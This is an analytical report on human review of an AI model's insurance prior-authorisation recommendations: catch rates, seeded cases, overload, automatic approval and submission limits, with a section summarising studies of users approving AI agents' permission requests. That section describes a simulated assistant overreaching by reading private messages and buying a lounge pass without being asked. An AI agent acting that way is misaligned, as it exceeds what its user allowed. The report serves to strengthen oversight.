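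High agreement between two reviewers who decide the same cases independently can be misleading. Suppose 30 of 600 recommendations are wrong, and each reviewer catches 60% of the errors, independently of the other. If they agree on all 570 correct recommendations, they will also agree on about 16 of the wrong ones, for an overall agreement rate of 97.6%. Two reviewers who accept every recommendation agree 100% of the time but catch no errors. Under the EDPS checklist from May 2026, organisations should document agreement rates, but a rising rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are catching more errors.

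The disagreements are more useful. Together, these two reviewers would find about 25 of the 30 errors, compared with 18 for either alone. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many errors there are. If each reviewer changes 18 recommendations, and 11 of those are changed by both, the estimated total is 18 × 18 ÷ 11, or about 29. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, as an error in an unread letter may well be. At 20 double reviews a day, which would take 120 minutes, the insurer would need 30 working days to cover 600 cases.

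Disagreement can also mean that the rules are unclear. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Real people may differ less or more than these personas. If two insurance reviewers keep disagreeing about the same coverage rule, though, the insurer should clarify the rule before counting either of them as wrong.

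### Seeded cases

Only cases with known answers measure the catch rate directly. To make a seeded case, the insurer can take an old request whose right answer is known from a careful check, change the identifying details and attach a wrong recommendation. The case then goes into the queue like any other, and the software discards the reviewer's decision so that no letter goes out. Reviewers should know that seeded cases exist but not which ones they are. The EDPS includes such tests in its checklist, as long as they don't harm anyone or make reviewers perform worse, and wants organisations to record the accuracy and speed of the response.

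The number of seeded cases the insurer needs depends on how large a fall in the catch rate it wants to detect. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% takes about 38 cases. The insurer could raise an alarm if reviewers catch 17 or fewer of them. The alarm would go off nearly 80% of the time if the true rate had fallen to 40%, and about 4% of the time if it were still 60%.

At 12 seeded cases a day, the insurer can run this test for the whole team every three to four days. Each reviewer sees an average of only 1.2 a day, so the same test takes about 32 working days for one person. Detecting a smaller change, such as 60% versus 50%, takes about 150 cases, or 13 working days for the team and half a year for one reviewer. Weekly rankings of individual reviewers would therefore be mostly noise.

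Seeded cases can also test whether the insurer's reviewers tire. If the insurer places six in the first hour of each day and six in the last, after 13 working days it will have 78 from each period. That is about enough to distinguish a 60% catch rate in the first hour from a 40% rate in the last. The insurer could then use this measurement instead of the assumed curves in Turan and FALCON.

At six minutes each, 12 seeded cases take 72 minutes a day. Reviewers have time for this with the original screen, but not with all the additions to it. The additions lengthen each review to nearly seven minutes and leave only 75 minutes free, so the seeded cases would take about 82 minutes and push utilisation just past 100%. The insurer would have to drop one of the additions or hire the eleventh reviewer. Measuring the catch rate seems more important than some of the additions, since without it the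 insurer can't tell whether any of them work.

The result applies only to errors like the seeded ones. If all 12 are obvious, the measured catch rate will be too high. The set should include wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals, and some errors that depend on a scanned page. After each one, the screen can tell reviewers whether they caught it, which gives them some of the feedback their work otherwise lacks.

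### Quotas, rotation and practice

The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, and says it is not a test of legal compliance. The checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift but doesn't suggest a number. A quota of 60 cases per reviewer would be too low for the insurer, because its ten reviewers could then handle exactly 600 cases, with no slack. A quota of 65 would put utilisation at 92%. The checklist also calls for reviewers to do no other work during oversight, and for compulsory "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. Breaks of five minutes in every hour would take up 350 minutes of the team's working time each day and raise utilisation from 86% to 94%.

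Reviewers may, over time, lose the skills they need to disagree with the model. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens these skills because people who mostly approve a machine's work get little practice at doing it themselves. They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Their evidence comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing and coding, so it is unclear how quickly an insurance reviewer would lose skill.

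Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and share long or high-stakes oversight in shifts. They also want organisations to remove output targets that discourage scrutiny, and to exclude anyone who benefits from an approval from the reviewer's role. The EDPS checklist also includes rotation across tasks and periodic tests of how people decide without the system. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals are sensible, but they come from a position paper that did not test them.

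The insurer's reviewers already get some of this practice, because they record a first judgement before they see the recommendation. Comparing those judgements with the known answers in seeded cases would show whether unaided skill is declining, without taking any extra time. But a reviewer who expects the model's answer in a few seconds may not try very hard, so it makes sense to withhold the recommendation altogether in one or two cases a day.

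Audits can find kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. The checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate, and calls for a sample that includes both positive and negative outcomes. It also calls for independent outside audits. At 10%, the insurer would audit 60 cases a day. If each takes 20 minutes, the work takes 1,200 minutes a day, or nearly three full-time people, and would uncover about one missed error a day. A 1% sample would take 120 minutes a day and find about one missed error every eight working days. Estimating the catch rate therefore takes much less time with seeded cases, and the insurer can use a small audit to choose new kinds of error to seed.

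### When to act

Measurements help only if someone has decided in advance how to respond to them. The EDPS wants reviewers to have the authority to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic problem. The thresholds below are based on the insurer's own figures, not on any law or experiment, so another organisation would need to work out its own.

| Measure | Threshold | Action |
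|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Above 90% for two weeks | Add review time before the inflow rises further |
| Age of the oldest urgent case | 7 hours, half the time allowed | A supervisor assigns it to a named reviewer |
| Share past deadline | Any urgent case, or 1% of all cases in a week | Find the cause and check whether the expiry rule hid earlier ones |
| Time per case | More than 5% of acceptances take under 90 seconds | Send those cases to a second reviewer and look at workloads |
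| Override rate | Below 2.4% or above 3.6% in a week, which chance alone would rarely cause | Use the seeded results to tell a change in the model from a change in the reviewers |
| Agreement between reviewers | Three disagreements about the same coverage rule in a month | Clarify the rule |
| Seeded cases | 17 or fewer caught out of 38 | Repeat the test at once, and reduce workloads if the result holds |

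A high override rate needs a different response from a low one. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until its developers have fixed it. If the insurer's reviewers started changing 10% of recommendations, the insurer should stop using the system until it is fixed, rather than hire more reviewers.

The test with seeded cases will raise about three false alarms a year, so the first step after an alarm is to repeat the test. If the share of errors that reviewers catch really has fallen from 60% to 40%, six more errors will get through each day in the meantime. At 12 seeded cases a day, the second test would take just over three days, and about 19 extra errors would get through. Using 24 seeded cases a day would halve both the time and the extra errors, but it would add 72 minutes of review a day when the team may already be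 struggling.

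## When cases outrun reviewers: limiting the inflow or approving automatically

Suppose the insurer starts receiving 900 cases a day instead of 600 because doctors have begun drafting their requests with AI. Its ten reviewers have time for only 700, so 200 are left over each day. For a few days, it is usually safest to hold the extra cases and review them later. If the rise lasts, the insurer needs fewer cases or more reviewers. In the meantime, it can reasonably let some of the model's recommendations take effect without review.

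The figure of 700 assumes six-minute reviews. With all the additions to the review screen, a review takes nearly seven minutes and the team can handle only about 610 cases, so the insurer would have to drop those additions during the overload.

### Four ways to handle 900 cases

If the model is still wrong in 5% of cases, 45 of the 900 recommendations are wrong. The table compares four responses.

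| What the insurer does | Errors that escape review | Errors in unreviewed cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 200 random cases automatically | 14 of 35 | 10 | 24 |
| Cuts every review to 4 minutes 40 seconds | 22 of 45 | 0 | 22 |
| Approves the 200 safest cases automatically | 17 of 43 | 2 | 19 |
| Holds 200 cases and reviews them later | 18 of 45 | 0 | 18 |

The second row needs an estimate of how many errors a shorter review would miss. Bartolucci and Vivo use this curve for the chance that an error is still there after r minutes of review:

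p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance that the recommendation was wrong before review, p∞ is the part of that chance that no amount of review would remove, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. Reviewers find fewer errors in each minute than in the one before. If p∞ is zero and reviewers catch 60% of errors in six minutes, κ is about 0.153 per minute. Sharing 4,200 minutes among 900 cases gives each one 4 minutes 40 seconds, and the catch rate falls to 51%. In the insurer's timed trial, reviewers caught 50% of errors in four minutes and 60% in six, which would suggest a catch rate of about 53%, with 21 errors missed instead of 22.

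Shortening every review does slightly better than skipping 200 random cases because reviewers find the most errors in the first minutes of a review. But if they spend the first two minutes of each case opening the record and reading the request, each option lets about 24 errors through.

The third row assumes that the insurer can find 200 cases of which only 1% are wrong. In its calibration data, the typed records marked 98% are such a group, and a day with 900 cases would include about 525 of them. If the insurer chose from all cases marked 98%, including those with scanned pages, about 2% would be wrong. The total would rise from 19 to 20, and patients with scanned pages would bear more than their share of the unreviewed errors.

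The best and worst rows differ by six errors a day. Without review, 45 would take effect, so even a badly overloaded team prevents a lot of harm.

### When to hold a case

Holding lets the fewest errors through, but it makes 200 people a day wait. Whether that is worth it depends on four things:

- p, the chance that the recommendation is wrong
- c, the catch rate
- H, the harm done if a wrong recommendation takes effect
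- D, the cost of the delay

If the recommendation takes effect now, the expected harm is p × H. If the insurer holds the case and reviews it later, the delay costs D and some errors still escape, so the expected cost is D + p × (1 − c) × H. Holding is better when

p × c × H > D

If a decision has a 5% chance of being wrong and reviewers catch 60% of errors, p × c is 3%, so the harm from an error must be more than 33 times the harm from the delay. At the same catch rate, it must be more than 167 times the harm from the delay if the chance of error is 1%, and more than eight times if the chance is 20%.

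The rule gives different results for approvals and refusals. If the model wrongly recommends a scan, the insurer loses $500, and 3% of that is $15. The insurer should therefore hold the case only if waiting does the patient less than $15 worth of harm, and a few more days with a painful knee may well do more. If the model recommends refusal, the patient goes without the scan whether the insurer holds the case or refuses it. Holding it might delay physiotherapy or an appeal, but a wrongful refusal could mean months of pain.

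In a surge, then, the insurer should review or hold the refusals and let only recommendations to approve care take effect unreviewed. If a fifth of the 900 recommendations are refusals, reviewers have time for all 180 of them and for 520 of the 720 approvals. The other 200 approvals take effect without review. If 1% of those are wrong, the insurer pays for two unnecessary scans a day, or $1,000. That expense also gives it a reason to end the overload, one it would lack if refusals took effect unreviewed.

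An unnecessary scan is a fairly mild mistake. For treatments that could injure the patient, H is much larger, so the insurer should review approvals too.

### Why holding works only for a short surge

The rule works only if somebody has time to review the held cases. If the inflow returns to 600 after five days, the insurer has 1,000 cases waiting and can work through an extra 100 a day, so catching up takes ten working days. After a 20-day surge, it has 4,000 cases waiting, which is nearly six days' work for the whole team and takes 40 working days to clear alongside the normal inflow. If the insurer restored all the additions to its screen too early, the team could clear only about 11 extra cases a day, and even the five-day backlog would last about 90 working days.

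The harm from delay also grows as people wait. A patient may barely notice one extra day, but after three weeks the knee could be worse and the doctor's request out of date. As the wait lengthens, more held cases will fail the test that justified holding them, and they may be decided under their expiry rule anyway.

If the inflow stays at 900, the insurer needs 15 reviewers to bring utilisation back to 86%. Otherwise it has to reduce the number of cases, either by limiting requests at intake or by using the model for fewer decisions. An insurer creates much of its own workload by requiring approval in advance, so it could drop that requirement for treatments it nearly always approves. A bank could set its fraud model to flag fewer payments, and a company could run fewer AI agents at once.

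Using the model for more cases can also help an overloaded team, but only if it saves reviewers time. Bartolucci and Vivo show that it does so when the time to review a case, plus the average time to repair missed errors, is less than the time to decide the case by hand. Suppose deciding a request without the model takes eight minutes. Then 600 requests a day need 4,800 minutes, more than the team has. With the model, each request takes six minutes of review and an average of 18 seconds for appeals, so the team can keep up if at least 59% of requests go through the model. At 900 requests a day, the team would be overloaded even if every request went through the model.

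That calculation can easily make the model look better than it is. If patients' doctors spend hours correcting wrongful refusals, the insurer's figures don't include that time, even though the errors caused the work.

### Reviewers check less when the queue is long

The insurer may never get to choose among the four responses, because its reviewers may start checking less before any manager makes a decision. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a busier queue not only raises the threshold for checking an output at all, but also shortens the reviews that do take place:

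review time = (1/κ) × ln(chance of error ÷ threshold)

If the cost of delaying the queue doubles, the threshold doubles too, and with the insurer's κ, every review becomes about four and a half minutes shorter. A reviewer would spend about nine minutes on a case with a 20% chance of being wrong if the threshold were 5%, four and a half minutes if it were 10%, and none if it were 20%.

If real reviewers reason like this, warning them about automation bias will do little, and the insurer will have to shorten the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo add that busy periods often bring riskier cases, so reviewers may check less when checking matters most. They derived this mathematically and did not observe reviewers.

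This would be much like automatic approval, except that the records would show 900 cases as reviewed. An insurer that openly approves 200 cases without review at least knows which ones to check later.

### When the inflow keeps growing

AI can make requests cheap to write, so the inflow may keep growing after the first jump. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that hiring can't keep up with that kind of growth. The load on reviewers is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity stays the same, then

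years until overload = ln(capacity ÷ load) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

If the caseload grows 30% a year, doubling review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Adding a constant amount of capacity each year also only delays overload. Preventing it requires a workforce that grows by as large a percentage each year as the load.

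Naito therefore prefers measures that slow growth. But extra capacity may matter more at first for a team that is already busy. The insurer would reach overload in about seven months if its caseload grew 30% a year from the original 600 cases a day. Halving the growth rate would extend that to 13 months, and doubling capacity would extend it to more than three years. Doing both would extend it to six years.

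The argument applies where errors can do serious harm, no mechanical check can establish the right answer, a person or organisation is accountable for errors, and anyone can submit cases. Naito's examples are patent offices, courts and peer review. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Adding reviewers may be enough in a hospital, because its own staff can't produce unlimited scans to diagnose. The insurer is in between, because its doctors could send more requests per patient but it has a limited number of patients. Its 30% growth could hardly continue for decades.

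Naito proposes to combine three measures:

- a limit on submissions from each verified person
- a score for how much work a submission is likely to need, based on things a computer can count, such as pages and patent claims
- a cap on the total time that reviewers spend

Anyone who exceeds the limit or scores too highly has to give up some of their own time. Naito gives the example of waiting in an office for two hours or more per extra submission, but does not recommend it. The cap protects reviewers from overwork, but the queue can still grow for submitters.

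In Naito's simulation, adding the limit and the score postpones overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, from year 5 to year 8. This result depends on assumed ranges, because Naito had no data on how strongly the score would reduce the load or how soon people would learn to get around it. If the score's effect fades within about six years, the advantage disappears in most runs. The model also assumes, without direct evidence, that the review time each submission needs grows by 10 to 40% a year. If only the number of submissions grows, the limit alone prevents overload for all 30 years simulated. The limit is also the safer of the two measures, since it never did worse than extra review alone when running it took nothing away from reviewers.

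### Who bears the cost of a limit

A limit can keep out people with good reasons to submit. Naito replies that the right to submit does not include a right to immediate processing, and that an overloaded institution already rations its attention through delay and careless review. The institution would record the legal date of each submission on arrival, so inventors don't lose priority while waiting.

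This works less well for medical care, because patients may be in pain while they wait, whatever the date on their request. Naito would exempt urgent cases or give them priority, identifying them by their formal type so that nobody has to judge their content first. The insurer could rely on the "urgent" box that doctors tick, although some doctors would soon tick it for every request. Naito also accepts that a limit would be much harder to justify in court proceedings, because access to a court is a right.

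Waiting would be hardest for disabled people, people far from an office and people on low incomes, while a large company could pay employees to wait. A fee would be even more unequal, since an amount high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many others. Naito suggests hardship waivers, a maximum wait, and quotas or lotteries if the necessary wait would be unreasonable. The burdens of waiting are fairly certain, but the benefit, a few extra years of proper review, depends on untested assumptions. Naito acknowledges this and does not claim that requiring a wait is worthwhile in any particular field.

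A monthly limit on each doctor's requests would hurt doctors with the sickest patients. The insurer would do better to require fewer requests, for example by letting one request cover a whole course of treatment.

### Limits in practice

arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, introduced a limit on 1 October 2026. Its volunteer moderators screen papers but don't formally review them. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter produced almost 9,000 support tickets. That is growth of about 40% a year, compared with about 10% a year over the previous eight years. At 40%, doubling the number of moderators would buy about two years. CERN Courier reports that rejection rates have risen and that the number of submissions held back for a closer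 look has risen even faster.

arXiv now limits each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. According to 404 Media, arXiv had already begun restricting review articles and opinion pieces in computer science in 2025.

The limit applies to whoever submits the paper rather than to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A researcher without co-authors can't do that. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that the pace at which research appears now depends on moderators' time rather than on how much research people do. The second point describes throttling accurately, but it also applies to a long queue, where people aren't told in advance how much they may submit.

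Starting in November 2025, SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months. According to Cohen (2026), its director, this gave its moderators relief and time to write a policy. A temporary closure like this is simple and has a clear end, but it shuts out good papers along with bad ones.

Patent offices have tried limiting the size of each application. According to Naito, the US Patent Office adopted a rule in 2007 allowing each applicant 25 claims as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge. The European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims in 2008. Applicants then filed fewer claims, but their protection remained as broad. If the insurer limits the number of requests, it should likewise expect longer ones and track how long each review takes.

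### What people do with too many requests

AI agents pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since an agent can request permission faster than its user can consider the requests. A user can answer every request, let a model filter them, or write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared these approaches with 113 participants without a software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

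| | Approve every action | A model filters first | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests shown | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve or reject each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the filtered group's, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, but the results were similar among those recruited before that.

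The rules mostly failed because participants used them to postpone decisions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. The insurer's plan for a surge could fail in the same way if it leaves managers to decide each case as it comes.

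The experiment is weaker evidence about automatic approval. The filtering model passed all seven excessive actions on to the participants, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the model wrongly approves one. Filtering reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10, but people did not block more of the excessive ones. Perhaps 18 decisions are too few to tire anyone. Some of the excessive actions were also quite harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and nobody's real money or data was at stake.

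Real users describe more pressure. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," said one interviewee. Another described generating code without reading it when a deadline was three hours away.

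About three quarters of the 107 practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what people want, since it may come from fatigue. A high acceptance rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, so the insurer should instead use careful checks to decide which cases are safest to exempt from review.

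### The case for automatic approval

Review can make decisions worse. The worked example assumes that reviewers never change a right recommendation, but real reviewers sometimes do. Let f be the share of right recommendations that they wrongly change. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, review prevents more errors than it causes only when

p × c > (1 − p) × f

If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, review reduces total errors only when reviewers wrongly change fewer than about 3.2% of the model's right recommendations. For the safest cases, where the model is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is 0.6%. A reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of right recommendations would therefore improve results on average but make them worse for the safest cases. In the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, most professionals would have earned more by always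 following the model. As models improve, reviewers need to be more accurate to add anything.

Naito objects that a low error rate isn't enough, because what matters is the number of serious failures. If applications triple while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. That is a reason to limit the number of applications, but it doesn't show that a reviewer who is less accurate than the model should check each one. Correct approvals, which help people, would also roughly triple. Naito's stronger point is about accountability. A person who signs for an unchecked decision is certifying a review that never happened. An organisation can avoid that by recording the decision as automatic and taking responsibility for it. Where a law requires human review, though, a low error rate doesn't remove the duty.

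Automatic approval is also reasonable when waiting is dangerous. The holding rule supports approving the urgent back scan once its deadline passes, because a $500 scan is worth holding only if the delay costs less than $15.

When someone can easily undo a decision, H is small and the same rule favours acting at once. Yan suggests giving users a short countdown to cancel an agent's reversible action and an option to undo it afterwards. Users then don't have to approve each action, but this protects only those who are watching. Some actions also look reversible but aren't, since deleting an embarrassing post, for example, doesn't make everyone forget it.

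The strongest argument against automatic approval is that its advantages depend on knowing p. The insurer needs careful checks to establish that a group of cases is 1% wrong, and the results go out of date when the model or the inflow changes. A sudden surge is a sign that the inflow has changed. If the extra 300 requests a day come from doctors using AI to write persuasive justifications, the model may be wrong far more often on them than on earlier requests. The insurer should exclude any new kind of request from automatic approval until it has checked a sample.

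### A procedure for a surge

The insurer should decide on these steps before it needs them. Their order follows from the calculations above, but the thresholds are untested suggestions for this insurer.

1. A duty manager declares the surge when the team can't clear the day's cases by the end of the next working day. Any reviewer may ask for a declaration. The manager's pay shouldn't depend on the cost of care or the number of cases closed. The declaration lapses after five working days, and only the medical director can renew it.
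2. The manager checks whether the model is failing. If reviewers are changing more recommendations than usual, or many requests are of a new kind, nothing takes effect unreviewed until someone has found out why.
3. The insurer finds more review time. It drops the optional steps on the screen and borrows trained reviewers from other work. Reviewing 200 extra cases takes 1,200 minutes, so three more people would be enough. Two hours' overtime from each of the ten reviewers would also cover it, but tired reviewers may miss more.
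4. Reviewers take urgent cases first, then refusals, then the approvals most likely to be wrong. They keep the full six minutes for each case.
5. The insurer holds any remaining refusals, as well as approvals of treatments that could injure the patient, and tells those patients when to expect an answer. Each held case keeps its original deadline.
6. If there are still too many cases, the insurer lets some of the safest approvals take effect. About 420 of the 900 cases would qualify if a fifth of the 525 safest are refusals. It picks the 200 at random, because Bartolucci and Vivo warn that people may learn to exploit a fixed threshold. A doctor with a doubtful request then can't count on its escaping review.
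7. The software marks these decisions as automatic, both in the records and in the letters to patients. The insurer leaves them out when it calculates override rates.
8. After the surge, experienced reviewers carefully check a random sample of the unreviewed cases. For a five-day surge, they could check 100 of the 1,000. If four or more are wrong, they go through the rest. That would happen only about 2% of the time if the true error rate were 1%, and about 74% of the time if it were 5%. At 20 minutes each, the sample takes 2,000 minutes, or a little over three days of the team's spare time once the inflow is back to 600.
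9. The insurer corrects what it can. It doesn't ask patients to pay for scans that it approved by mistake. If the errors have a common cause, such as one clinic's template, it looks for the same cause in cases that reviewers accepted during the surge.

If the medical director has to renew a surge declaration more than once, or the insurer declares a third surge within a year, the insurer should treat the higher inflow as permanent. It then has to hire reviewers, require approval for fewer treatments, or agree on limits with the clinics that send the most requests.
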